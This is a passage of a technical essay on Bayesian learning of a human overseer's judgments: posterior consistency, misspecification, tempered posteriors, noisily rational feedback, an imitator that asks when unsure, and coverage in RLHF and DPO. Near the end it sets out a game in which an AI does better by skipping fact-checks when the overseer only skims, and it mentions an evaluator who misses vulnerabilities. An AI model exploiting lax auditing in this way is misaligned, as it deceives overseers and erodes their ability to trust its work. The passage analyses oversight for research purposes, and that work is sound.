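These examples do not show that failure is common in practice. The same location prior succeeds when the true density has a single peak, and *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions* (Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart, 2000) suggests that the counterexamples may have received too much emphasis. Diaconis and Freedman conclude that in problems with many unknowns, "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". They recommend inventing data sets, computing the posterior for each, and revising the prior if the answer looks unreasonable. A developer could do this with simulated overseers before collecting any real feedback.

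### Schwartz's condition

By the mid-1960s, Lorraine Schwartz had found a condition that rules out these failures. For every ε above zero, the prior must give positive probability to the set of hypotheses whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from T, with the expected value taken under T, is below ε. If judgments are independent, the posterior then concentrates on every weak neighbourhood of T, which for scores means every set of distributions with nearly the same cumulative probabilities as T.

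The capped hypotheses fail this test however high the cap, because each gives probability zero to counts that T sometimes produces, which makes its divergence infinite. Q's divergence is 2 ln 3, or about 2.2, and no hypothesis has a smaller one. With finitely many possible values, however, hypotheses whose probabilities are close to T's also have a small divergence, so it is enough for the prior to give every neighbourhood positive probability.

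Schwartz's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The gentle weights in the table lead to T even though every capped hypothesis has infinite divergence. Kleijn gives another example, in which the scores fall in an interval of known length but unknown position. No prior can satisfy the condition there, yet the posterior converges to the true position.

Schwartz's condition also limits how far M's forecasts can be from T's on average. Suppose the prior gives weight w to hypotheses with divergence below ε. Then the expected total divergence of M's forecasts from T's over n judgments is at most ln(1/w) + nε. For example, if w is one in a million and ε is 0.001, the expected average divergence over 100,000 judgments is at most 0.00114, and by Pinsker's inequality the expected average gap between the forecasts is at most 0.024. Because the condition holds for every ε above zero, the expected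 average gap goes to zero as n grows. M and T therefore reach the kind of on-average agreement that almost weak merging describes.

### Right forecasts from wrong hypotheses

Weak neighbourhoods can contain densities that look nothing like the true one. For example, a density on the scale from 0 to 1 that alternates between 2 and 0 on thousands of tiny intervals has almost the same cumulative probabilities as the uniform distribution. But it gives zero probability to half of the scale, so its total variation distance from uniform is 1/2. Statisticians therefore also ask for *Hellinger consistency*, which requires the posterior to concentrate on densities close to T in Hellinger distance. Hellinger distance goes to zero exactly when total variation distance does.

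The two kinds of consistency are equivalent for counts and verdicts, so the difference matters only for continuous scores. For those scores, Schwartz's condition makes the posterior probability outside any weak neighbourhood of the truth fall exponentially, but the stronger kind of consistency needs further assumptions (Choi and Ramamoorthi, 2008, *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions*).

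In 1988, Barron found a case that satisfies Schwartz's condition but still fails in Hellinger distance. *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (Bariletto and Walker, 2025) analyses it in detail. The scores are uniform between 0 and 1. Half of the prior goes to a family of smooth densities that includes the uniform one, but with extremely little weight close to it. The other half goes to step densities. For each whole number N, these are all the densities that equal 2 on half of 2N² equal intervals and 0 on the rest. For N = 3, there are 18 intervals and 48,620 such densities. The total weight on the densities for each N is proportional to 1/N².

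After n scores, most step densities have been ruled out because they gave zero probability to a score that occurred. With very fine intervals, a share of about 2^−n remains by chance, and each of these gives the data 2^n times the likelihood that the true density does. The two factors cancel, so the total weight of the step densities shrinks only like 1/n. The total weight of the smooth densities falls below a multiple of e^(−2√n) for infinitely many n. For those n, the posterior puts almost all its probability on the step densities.

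The error barely affects the model's forecasts. Bariletto and Walker note that the average of the step densities under the prior is exactly the uniform distribution. After n scores, the average of the step densities that are still possible is nearly uniform, because they agree with each other only on the few intervals where scores have already fallen. An overseer who expects uniform scores would therefore find little to object to in the model's predictions. The error would matter to someone who read the hypothesis the model gives the most weight as an explanation of how the overseer judges.

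According to Bariletto and Walker, Barron's example remains the only known one of its kind, and its prior fails only when the truth is exactly uniform. They prove that such a failure requires a precise coincidence, at least in models where the posterior settles on densities whose average advantage per judgment over the truth is bounded. For some γ above zero and infinitely many n, the prior must give total probability of about e^(−γn) to the densities that fit the first n judgments about e^(γn) times better than the truth. In Barron's example, γ is ln 2. They argue that nobody could arrange this coincidence without knowing T in advance.

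Bariletto, Flores and Walker (2025), in *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability*, reach a similar conclusion for models with a fixed number of parameters. If Schwartz's condition holds, the posterior can miss the true density only if the model contains densities far from it that oscillate around it ever faster. Mixtures of, say, five normal curves can't include such densities because their number of oscillations is limited, but infinite mixtures can for almost any true density. A large neural network also has a fixed number of parameters, but it can produce so many shapes that this limit probably gives little practical assurance that the posterior will find the truth.

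Both results assume Schwartz's condition. They give good reason not to worry about Barron's example, but they do not apply to Freedman's prior or the location problem, where the condition fails.

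## When the overseer fits none of the model's hypotheses

A prior can also contain no hypothesis close to the law that produces the judgments, which statisticians call misspecification. This is probably normal for a model of a person, since nobody can list hypotheses that describe a human judge exactly.

Suppose the overseer approves each draft with probability 1/2 and knows it, so H and T are the same. The model's only hypotheses are that the approval rate is 1/3 or 2/3, and it starts with equal weight on each. An approval is twice as likely under 2/3 as under 1/3, and a rejection is half as likely, so each approval doubles the odds for 2/3 and each rejection halves them. The logarithm of the odds is therefore a random walk that moves up or down by ln 2 with equal probability. If d is the number of approvals minus rejections, the odds for 2/3 are 2^d to 1.

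If 55 of the first 100 drafts pass, the model favors a pass rate of 2/3 by 1,024 to 1, and if 45 pass, it favors 1/3 by the same odds. There is a 37% chance of a split at least this uneven. After 10,000 verdicts, there is a 93% chance that the model is more than 99.9% certain of one of the two wrong rates, and a 50% chance that its odds exceed about 10^20 to 1.

The model never settles, because this random walk reaches every height on both sides of zero infinitely often. But the reversals become rare. However long the record is, there is about an even chance that the odds stay on one side throughout its second half, so someone watching the model could easily think it had finished learning.

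When the model is nearly certain of either rate, its forecast for the next draft is off by about 1/6. The periods when it gives the two rates near even odds take up a shrinking share of the record, so the average gap between M and H tends to 1/6, and even almost weak merging fails. Weak dominance fails too, because the likelihood ratio Y_t shrinks exponentially, by a factor of about 0.94 per verdict.

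*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) discusses the same effect with candidate rates of 0.2 and 0.8. It links the effect to a conjecture in evolutionary biology that such unwarranted certainty explains why Bayesian methods are often overconfident about family trees of species.

### The closest hypothesis

An exact tie like this is unusual. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (relative entropy) from T. If the overseer approves with probability p and a hypothesis has rate q, the divergence is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). By the law of large numbers, each verdict raises the log odds in favor of the hypothesis with the smaller divergence by, on average, the difference between the two divergences.

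If the overseer's rate is 0.6, the divergence is 0.010 for the hypothesis 2/3 and 0.148 for 1/3. The log odds for 2/3 then rise by about 0.139 per verdict on average, and after 1,000 verdicts the odds are typically around 10^60 to 1. If the rate is 1/2, both divergences are 0.059, and Berk's result implies only that the posterior stays on these two hypotheses.

Misspecification also slows learning. After 50 verdicts, the probability that the model still favours 1/3 is about 6% if the true rate is 0.6, and about 0.5% if the true rate is 2/3.

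Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a version of Berk's result for very large hypothesis classes. Their version needs stronger conditions than consistency does when one of the hypotheses is true. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which positive prior probability near the closest hypothesis is not enough to make the posterior concentrate there. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends Berk's result to learners whose own actions change the data.

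Even when the posterior finds the closest hypothesis, that hypothesis may predict badly. Relative entropy heavily penalizes a hypothesis for giving a tiny probability to something that happens. Suppose the overseer approves 98% of drafts, and the model considers only two hypotheses. The first gives rejection a probability of 10^-20, and the second gives it 1/2. The first is off by 0.02 and the second by 0.48, but the penalty for rejections raises the first hypothesis's divergence to 0.82, compared with 0.60 for the second. The posterior therefore settles on the second.

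A model can also fail by averaging over differences between cases. Suppose the overseer approves 90% of replies about refunds and 10% of replies about staff behaviour, and the two kinds are equally common. A model that allows only one approval rate converges to 0.5. This matches the overall share of approvals, but it differs by 0.4 from the actual approval rate for each kind of reply.

### A good rule that loses to lucky ones

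In both cases, the posterior reaches the closest hypothesis. *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) constructs a problem in which the posterior never reaches it, even with unlimited data.

In an oversight version of their problem, the model has an infinite list of yes-or-no cues, such as "the draft apologizes", and looks for the one that best predicts the overseer's verdict. One good cue is wrong on 20% of drafts. Every other cue is bad: it is right on all routine drafts, but on each contentious draft it matches the verdict with probability 1/2, independently of the other cues. If 70% of drafts are contentious, each bad cue is wrong 35% of the time.

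To apply Bayes' rule, the model must turn each cue into a probability distribution. It does this by assuming the cue has an unknown error rate that is the same for every draft. This assumption is the misspecification, because the bad cues make all their errors on contentious drafts.

After 10,000 drafts, about 7,000 of them contentious, the chance that a given bad cue has been right every time is 2^−7,000. But the list is infinite, so some bad cue has been right every time, and the first is typically at around position 2^7,000. If the prior declines slowly along the list, this lucky cue has a prior probability of roughly 2^−7,000, and it fits the record perfectly. The good cue has a high prior probability, but with 2,000 errors it gives the record a probability of only about 2^−7,219. The lucky cue therefore ends up more probable than the good one by a factor of roughly 2^200. Its luck does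 not continue, and another lucky cue eventually replaces it, but that one predicts new drafts no better.

Grünwald and Langford proved that a learner that uses the single most probable hypothesis can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 0.36 in such problems when the best cue has an error rate of 0.20. The same holds for learners that choose the hypothesis that gives the shortest description of the data. For full Bayesian averaging, they proved that the error rate can reach almost 0.259 in a modified problem, and they suspect that 0.36 is possible there too. The failure occurs even if the prior gives the best cue a probability close to 1.

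A simpler method picks the cue with the smallest sum of its observed error rate and a penalty, √((ln(1/P) + ln m)/(2m)), where P is the cue's prior probability and m is the number of drafts. After 10,000 drafts, the lucky cue's penalty alone is about 0.49, while the good cue's total is about 0.22 if its prior probability is high, so the method picks the good cue. The method's error rate always converges to the best available one.

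Grünwald and Langford agree that their exact problem is unlikely to arise in practice. They also needed a prior that declines slowly, although a faster decline reduces the damage without eliminating it. They argue that related failures could occur in less artificial settings because people routinely convert classifiers into probabilities this way.

### Regression and the learning rate

Grünwald and van Ommen found such a failure in ordinary linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Suppose the overseer gives each draft a numerical score, and each draft has 50 measured features, of which only the first four affect the score. Half the drafts are blank templates, whose features and scores are always zero. Scores on the other drafts include random noise.

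The learner considers models that use the first p features, for every p from 0 to 50, and assumes the noise is equally large on all drafts. That assumption is false because the templates have no noise. Still, one hypothesis has exactly the right weights on the right four features, and it is the closest to T in relative entropy.

In simulations averaged over 30 runs, standard Bayesian learning favoured models with far too many features. Until about 100 judgments, its squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis, and it overestimated its accuracy. It eventually recovered, but took much longer with 100 features than with 50, and Grünwald and van Ommen think it would never recover with infinitely many. When they removed the templates and gave all drafts equal noise, standard learning did very well.

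The failure is possible because an average of hypotheses can predict better than any of them. In the opening example, the rates 1/3 and 2/3 are both wrong, but their equal-weight average, 1/2, is exactly right. In the regression problem, the average over many complicated models predicted the scores on blank templates with very high confidence. Its logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome, gained more from the templates than it lost on other drafts. The average therefore scored better than the best single hypothesis, even though it predicted ordinary drafts poorly.

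If the average predicts much better than even the best hypothesis, a developer has strong evidence that the model's assumptions are wrong. When the data come from a hypothesis drawn from the prior, the probability that the average beats that hypothesis by K or more in total logarithmic score is at most e^−K. In one simulated run, the average led the best hypothesis by more than 30 after about 90 judgments, which would have a probability below 10^−13 if the model's assumptions were right.

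Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to slow learning by raising the likelihood of each hypothesis to a power η, called the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior. With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, with η = 0 the learner ignores the data, and with η = 0.1 ten judgments count about as much as one. Statisticians call the result a tempered posterior.

Their method for choosing η, SafeBayes, tries a range of values on the record so far. For each value, it adds up the logarithmic loss the learner should expect if it predicted each judgment with a single hypothesis, drawn at random from the tempered posterior just before that judgment. It picks the value with the smallest total. Because the learner uses one hypothesis at a time, it cannot benefit from averaging them. SafeBayes reduced the errors to near the best achievable in the misspecified problem and did little harm when the model was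 correct. Ordinary Bayesian methods for choosing η failed because they left it too close to 1.

More recent work supports a limited role for this repair. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) shows that when tempered and ordinary posteriors both converge, they settle on the same hypotheses, whatever the learning rate. A lower rate can still help where the conditions for convergence hold only when the rate is small. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) cites a related result that, for any bounded learning rate, forecasts approach those of the best-fitting hypothesis as data accumulate.

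In the opening example, with η = 0.1, the model's typical odds after 10,000 verdicts are about 100 to 1 instead of about 10^20 to 1. But after a million verdicts they reach about 10^20 to 1, so a fixed learning rate only postpones the false certainty.

Choosing η is also difficult. One proposal is to pick the value that makes data simulated from the fitted model look most like the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that this can fail completely in simple models with normally distributed noise. If the noise level is known, the check gives the same result for every η. If it is unknown and the prior is a standard uninformative one, the check picks the same η regardless of the data. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) cites a comparison of several selection methods, none of which handled severe misspecification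 in every case. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) notes that a single learning rate generally cannot give correct uncertainty for all of a model's parameters at once.

Tempering therefore helps when one of the model's hypotheses about the overseer is good but the learner has trouble finding it. It does little when even the best hypothesis is poor.

### Wrong models of the people who judge

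AI developers often collect feedback as comparisons, where a person picks the better of two outputs. The usual interpretation assumes that people are *noisily rational*. Each output has a value to the person, and the probability of choosing A over B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two values. The person sometimes picks the output with the lower value, but does so less often when the difference in value is larger.

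But mistakes also depend on how easy a difference is to see. Suppose an overseer compares drafts that differ only in a typo and picks the clean one 99% of the time. When drafts differ only in a subtle factual error, the overseer picks the accurate one 55% of the time, because finding the error takes research. The formula turns these rates into value differences of ln(99/1), or 4.6, and ln(55/45), or 0.2, so in the model a typo matters 23 times as much as a factual error.

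More comparisons only strengthen this conclusion. With 10,000 comparisons of each kind, the standard errors are about 0.10 and 0.02, so the model puts almost all its probability on typos mattering more. If the overseer has to choose between an accurate draft with a typo and a typo-free draft with the false statement, the model predicts a 99% chance that they pick the typo-free one. That prediction may be right for a hurried overseer, but it would be badly wrong for the same overseer after someone had pointed out the false statement.

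A similar problem arises when the evaluator sees only part of what the AI did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an evaluator who misses a security vulnerability in AI-written code and gives the code a high score if it seems to work. With each such score, a learner who assumes that the evaluator saw everything becomes more confident that the evaluator doesn't mind vulnerabilities.

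Lang and Forré propose that the learner model what the evaluator believes about the AI's behaviour. In their framework, an output has features, the evaluator attaches a value to each feature, and the feedback reflects the features the evaluator believes are present. If the learner knows how outputs lead to the evaluator's beliefs, it can infer the values from the feedback.

For example, suppose an evaluator scores working code out of 10. The score is a base value plus b times the evaluator's probability that the code is secure, which is 0.95 normally and 0.2 when an automatic scanner has raised a warning. If the average scores are 8.8 without a warning and 4.3 with one, the difference of 4.5 equals 0.75b, so b is 6 and the base value is 3.1. The learner can work out that code with an undetected vulnerability is worth 3.1 to this evaluator, even though the evaluator gave it 8.8.

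This requires the evaluator's beliefs to vary enough. Without a scanner, the evaluator would always give security a probability of 0.95, and the scores would determine only the sum of the base value and 0.95b. Many values of b would fit equally well, however much feedback the evaluator gave. Lang and Forré call this *ambiguity*, and they call a belief model *complete* when feedback leaves none about the value of any output.

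A learner rarely knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly, so Lang and Forré also give a weaker condition. One belief model *covers* another if, for any values the evaluator might have, the first can reproduce both the true worth of each output and the feedback the evaluator would give. If the learner's model is complete and covers the true one, the learner can still recover the correct values.

Meeting one of the two conditions can make the other harder to meet. Suppose the learner also allows for an evaluator who dislikes scanner warnings in themselves. This covers more evaluators, but now the difference of 4.5 might come from a concern for security, an aversion to warnings or both, so the model is no longer complete. Lang and Forré tentatively suggest that the internal representations of large AI models, adapted to imitate human evaluators, could provide sufficiently rich belief models. Whether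 those representations meet the two conditions has to be tested empirically.

Developers also commonly pool the judgments of several annotators and treat them as one person's. Suppose three annotators rank drafts A, B and C from best to worst. One ranks them ABC, another BCA, and the third CAB. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If each annotator gives the same number of judgments, the pooled record shows each of these preferences two thirds of the time.

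No assignment of values to the three drafts can produce this circular pattern. The closest noisily rational fit gives all three the same value and predicts a probability of 1/2 for every comparison. With more data, the model assigns ever higher probability to "the overseer" being indifferent, although each annotator has firm preferences. Its predictions are off by 1/6 for the pool and by 1/2 for each individual. Fitting a separate model to each annotator avoids this but requires much more feedback from each person.

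### Agreeing on the verdicts and not on their meaning

In the examples so far, the model has a wrong idea of how judgments come about. Even a slight difference in such ideas can keep two observers from ever agreeing, even if both allow for every possibility. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) proved this in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* for observers who try to infer a hidden fact from the same series of signals.

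Suppose the overseer and the model both use the log of verdicts to judge whether the drafting system is reliable. The overseer is 99% sure that the long-run approval rate will be between 0.69 and 0.71 if the system is reliable, and between 0.29 and 0.31 if it is not. The model is 99% sure of slightly different ranges, 0.71 to 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.29. Each assigns the remaining 1% to the possibility that approvals work in some unknown way, in which case any rate is equally likely whether or not the system is reliable.

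If 70% of drafts pass in the long run, the overseer becomes almost certain that the system is reliable. For the model, a rate of exactly 0.70 lies outside both expected ranges, so it must come from the 1% case and gives no evidence about reliability. The model's probability therefore returns to its starting value. The table gives approximate probabilities that the system is reliable when exactly 70% of drafts pass, the overseer starts at 0.5 and the model starts at 0.2.

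| Verdicts | Overseer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 1.000 | 0.20 |

The two agree for a long time, because a record of moderate length is not enough to distinguish a rate of 0.70 from one of 0.72. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such a period of agreement always occurs when the uncertainty is small enough. They start to disagree only once the record is precise enough for the small differences to matter.

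Before seeing any verdicts, each observer is about 99% sure of learning the truth and equally sure that the other will not. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* describes a similar example, in which the observers' final beliefs differ on every possible record.

The general theorem applies to any two observers who are certain how signals depend on the hidden fact and who would therefore come to agree. One can always add a vanishingly small amount of uncertainty to their beliefs so that they end up a fixed distance apart on almost every record, even if both consider the same signal rates most likely.

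Only some kinds of uncertainty have this effect. In Acemoglu and colleagues' main example, agreement is fragile when the probability of unexpected rates falls off slowly, as with the Pareto distribution, and robust when it falls off quickly, as with the normal distribution. They also argue that people may not always know what counts as good news. In their example, inspectors are looking for a secret nuclear programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence for one, but residue in every building in the country would suggest that the instruments were faulty.

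This result is consistent with the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, because the two observers' priors are compatible and their forecasts of future verdicts do merge. They disagree only about reliability, which no number of verdicts can settle. A model can therefore predict an overseer's approvals perfectly and still draw a different conclusion from those approvals than the overseer does about whether the system is safe to use.

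### Broader hypotheses and sets of distributions

The obvious remedy is to give the model more hypotheses. In the opening example, allowing every rate between 1/3 and 2/3 works because the posterior then settles on 1/2. Adding the overseer's stated forecasts as another hypothesis with an initial weight of 1%, as proposed earlier, also works, because that weight would typically rise to about 99% after 200 verdicts.

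But it matters which hypotheses the designer adds. Grünwald and Langford show that adding all averages of the existing hypotheses can make decisions worse, even though averages can predict better than their members. Their example uses three cues. On half the drafts, all three match the verdict. On the other half, only one does, and it is equally likely to be any of the three. So each cue alone is wrong on a third of the drafts.

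The best average weights the three cues equally. It gives the actual verdict probability 1 on the first half of the drafts and 1/3 on the second half, which lowers the logarithmic loss from 0.92 to 0.79 bits per draft. But a learner that bases its decisions on these forecasts follows the majority of cues, which is wrong on the second half, so its error rate rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

A different extension, learning a separate forecast for each combination of cues, would have eliminated the errors, because whenever the cues disagree, the one in the minority is right. But this approach requires much more data as cues are added, since three cues have eight combinations and 50 have about 10^15. Solomonoff's incomputable prior is the extreme case of such flexibility.

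The other approach is to accept that no single distribution will be right. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which each hypothesis is a set of distributions, so it can describe some features of the overseer and leave the rest open. The learner chooses the plan with the best worst-case expected payoff over the set. This is meant to provide a guarantee that holds whenever T belongs to one of the sets, even if no hypothesis describes T exactly.

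Suppose the model can send a draft without review. Sending gains 1 if the overseer would have approved the draft and loses 1.5 otherwise, while asking the overseer gains and loses nothing. In the opening example, a model that assigns nearly all its probability to an approval rate of 2/3 computes an expected gain of 0.17 from sending, so it sends the draft. Since the true rate is 1/2, it loses 0.25 per draft on average.

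Now suppose the model's hypothesis is only that the approval probability stays between 0.4 and 0.6, varying in any way within that range. In the worst case, sending has an expected value of 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1.5 = −0.5, so the model asks the overseer.

This caution limits how closely the model's predictions can match the overseer's. The overseer's forecast of 1/2 always lies within the model's range, but because the hypothesis lets the probability change at any time, the range is still 0.4 to 0.6 after a million verdicts. The designer could narrow the range by assuming a fixed probability, but the model might then be wrong about an overseer whose standards drift. A wider range would cover more overseers but make the model request review more often, and a model that allowed for every possible overseer would never send a draft unreviewed.

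## Feedback that depends on what the AI does

The merging theorems take the sequence of judgments as given, but in practice an AI system helps to produce it. The overseer judges only the drafts that the system writes, may judge them differently after learning how the system behaves, and may even adopt new standards because of that behavior. In all these cases, the theorems can hold but guarantee much less than a designer wants.

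### Judgments nobody asked for

Suppose the AI can answer a complaint with an apology or with an offer of compensation. The overseer is certain that they approve apologies with probability 0.8 and compensation with probability 0.9. For apologies, the model gives equal weight to approval rates of 0.8 and 0.6, so its forecast is 0.7. For compensation, it gives weight 1/8 to a rate of 0.9 and weight 7/8 to a rate of 0.1, so its forecast is 0.2. The AI always writes the kind of draft with the higher forecast.

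The model's forecast for apologies always lies between 0.6 and 0.8, so the AI never offers compensation. The model's forecasts merge with the overseer's on every verdict the overseer will actually give, but their forecasts for compensation stay 0.7 apart forever because the model never receives a verdict on compensation. The model's prior is not the cause, because it gives the overseer's exact beliefs a weight of 1/16, and M therefore dominates H whichever drafts the AI writes. If the AI had offered compensation twice and the overseer had approved both drafts, the model's forecast for compensation would have risen from 0.2 to 0.84, and the AI would have switched to compensation.

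An AI that plans ahead might try offering compensation to learn from the result. But it would not do so if its model gave a high probability to a disastrous outcome, such as the company shutting the system down after one rejected offer. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that an agent may never learn to act well even if it plans optimally given its beliefs and its prior gives the truth positive weight.

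The disagreement is harmless while the AI keeps apologizing. It starts to matter when something changes, such as a new law requiring compensation for lost parcels.

### An imitator that asks

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a system that takes over a person's decisions but hands back those it is unsure about. In the complaints case, it would issue verdicts in the overseer's place. It has a list of hypotheses about how the overseer judges, and updates their weights only on verdicts the overseer gave.

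Before each verdict, the imitator ranks the hypotheses by weight. It keeps each hypothesis whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The imitator then gives each possible verdict the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it, and asks the overseer with the remaining probability.

For example, if the leading hypotheses assign approval probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the imitator approves with probability 0.6, rejects with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. With two leading hypotheses, the probability of asking equals the total variation distance between their forecasts. If they assigned a compensation draft approval probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the imitator would ask with probability 0.8.

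Cohen and colleagues assume that one hypothesis on the list describes the overseer exactly. If its prior weight is w, it stays among the leading hypotheses forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it stays there, the imitator never gives a verdict more probability than the overseer would, and the shortfalls across all verdicts add up to the probability that the imitator asks the overseer. The imitator therefore matches the overseer more closely when it is less likely to ask.

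Another theorem limits how much it asks. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and A is the number of possible actions, then

expected sum of θ_t³ ≤ A(24/w + 12)/α³.

Because the sum is finite, θ_t goes to zero, although the imitator may keep querying the human at ever longer intervals. The bound is far too loose for planning, at about 5 × 10^15 when w = 0.01, α = 0.0001 and there are two possible verdicts.

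The imitator did much better than this in a simulation by Cohen and colleagues, where it chose restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It started with 531,441 hypotheses about how a human agent would choose. About 12,300 of the 32,768 steps called for a recommendation. Over 20 runs, the imitator queried the human agent about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit.

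Cohen and colleagues' main result is that an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the person in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. This requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whoever takes it. The guarantee is weak, because the bound shrinks only like a power of a logarithm, but it holds however bad the event is.

The assumption that the list contains the truth is essential. The earlier overseer approves half of all drafts. If the imitator has only the hypotheses 1/3 and 2/3, with α = 0.0001, it at first asks the overseer about one third of the drafts. One hypothesis drops out of the leading group once approvals outnumber rejections by 14, or the reverse, which takes 196 questions on average. The imitator asks only when predictions in the leading group disagree, so with one hypothesis left it never asks again and never discovers its mistake.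 Cohen and colleagues name this assumption as a main weakness, along with the difficulty of choosing α without knowing w.

### Coverage

Developers who train language models on human preferences face a similar problem. They often collect judgments on the outputs of one version of a model and then train it towards the kinds of output that people preferred. The new version may frequently produce kinds of output that the old one rarely produced, and people will have judged few examples of these.

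*Coverage* measures how well the judged outputs represent those the new version will produce. In its strictest form, it requires that, for some constant C, the new version never produces an output with more than C times the probability the old version gave it. This is the dominance condition with c = 1/C, applied to outputs instead of judgments. Absolute continuity requires only that the new version never produce outputs the old version could not. Coverage is a finite-sample analogue of absolute continuity, because the size of C also indicates how many judgments a developer needs.

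For example, suppose the old version offered compensation in 0.1% of drafts and the new one offers it in 50%, which makes C at least 500. A set of 10,000 judged drafts from the old version includes only about ten offers of compensation. If the model's forecasts are off by 0.7 on drafts that offer compensation and perfect on the rest, their mean squared error is 0.0005 on the old drafts and 0.245 on the new ones, so a test on old drafts would hardly reveal the problem.

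*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses coverage to compare two ways of training on a fixed set of comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which output people prefer. They then sample new outputs from the language model, reward those that score well, and penalize the language model for drifting from its original version. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model's probabilities to fit the comparisons directly, without a reward model or new samples. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs good coverage of every version that training could produce, while RLHF needs it only for versions within a limited distance of the original.

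Their counterexample has three possible responses, of which the original model produces only two. Suppose it produces these two equally often and people like them equally. DPO's training objective depends only on the ratio between their two probabilities. So a model that gives each of them 1%, and 98% to the third response, which nobody has judged, fits the comparisons as well as a model that gives each 50%.

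The failure can occur even if training must also recover the value of each judged response to within a small error. With DPO's scaling parameter at 0.1, a common setting, errors of only 0.01 allow the model to give the third response a probability of nearly 10%. RLHF avoids this because it computes its penalty for moving away from the original model on the trained model's own samples, so giving the third response any probability would make the penalty infinite.

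Song and colleagues then added such a penalty to DPO. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the drift from the original version fell from 69 to 49.

However, sampling more outputs from the current model creates no new information about what people prefer, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025). They find more support for a different explanation of RLHF's success, that learning to recognize a good output is often easier than learning to produce one, and a simple reward model narrows the search. A Google DeepMind study, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), also found that neither coverage nor data quality alone could convincingly explain why online methods do better than offline ones. In the complaints case,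 scoring new compensation drafts with M would only repeat M's mistake, so the overseer has to judge some of the drafts.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when people judge new outputs after each round of training. Each update brings the model closer to the target, so its next outputs are more informative and the following update is more accurate. In the worst case, learning from a fixed set of judgments requires about C/ε² comparisons for an error of ε, where C is a related measure of coverage. Learning from fresh judgments in every round requires roughly the larger of C ln(R/ε) and R²/ε², where R limits how far the target can be from the starting model. If C is 10,000, R is 5 and ε is 0.1, these formulas give about a million comparisons for the fixed set and 39,000 for fresh judgments, ignoring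 constants.

This analysis assumes that the judge is noisily rational and that the model can represent the target exactly. The model also converges to the preferences of whoever supplies the judgments. If another AI system labels the outputs, the model learns that system's preferences, even where they differ from the overseer's.

Developers can further reduce the number of judgments they need by choosing which comparisons to ask about. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) sampled sixteen responses to each prompt and used 100 variants of a reward model to predict the preferred response in every pair. They requested a judgment on the pair where these predictions varied most, which resembles Cohen and colleagues' rule of asking when hypotheses disagree. With fewer than 20,000 judgments, their method matched the performance of offline training on 200,000.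 They extrapolate that the saving would be thousandfold at a million judgments.

The judge in this experiment was itself a reward model, trained on real human feedback, and it also scored the results. The experiment therefore shows fast learning about a judge whose preferences never change. The method also rarely collects judgments of responses that the language model hardly ever produces. If one draft in 10,000 offers compensation, a set of sixteen drafts has a 0.16% chance of including one that does. Kim and colleagues propose drawing half the judged outputs from a fixed distribution designed to make the judgments informative. In their theory, learning then no longer depends on coverage and reaches the target accuracy in two rounds.

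### An overseer who learns about the AI

In these examples, the verdicts depend only on the draft, but a real overseer also learns about the AI. They may skim drafts from a system that has been reliable and read more closely after catching a mistake. If the AI also adapts to the overseer, M's prior must give weight to the hypothesis that the overseer is forming beliefs about the AI, and H's prior must give weight to the hypothesis that the AI is forming beliefs about the overseer.

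Suppose that for each draft, the AI either checks the facts or takes a shortcut, and the overseer either audits the draft or skims it. An audit lowers the overseer's payoff by 1, and missing a shortcut lowers it by 4. The AI does better by taking the shortcut if the overseer skims, and by checking the facts if the overseer audits.

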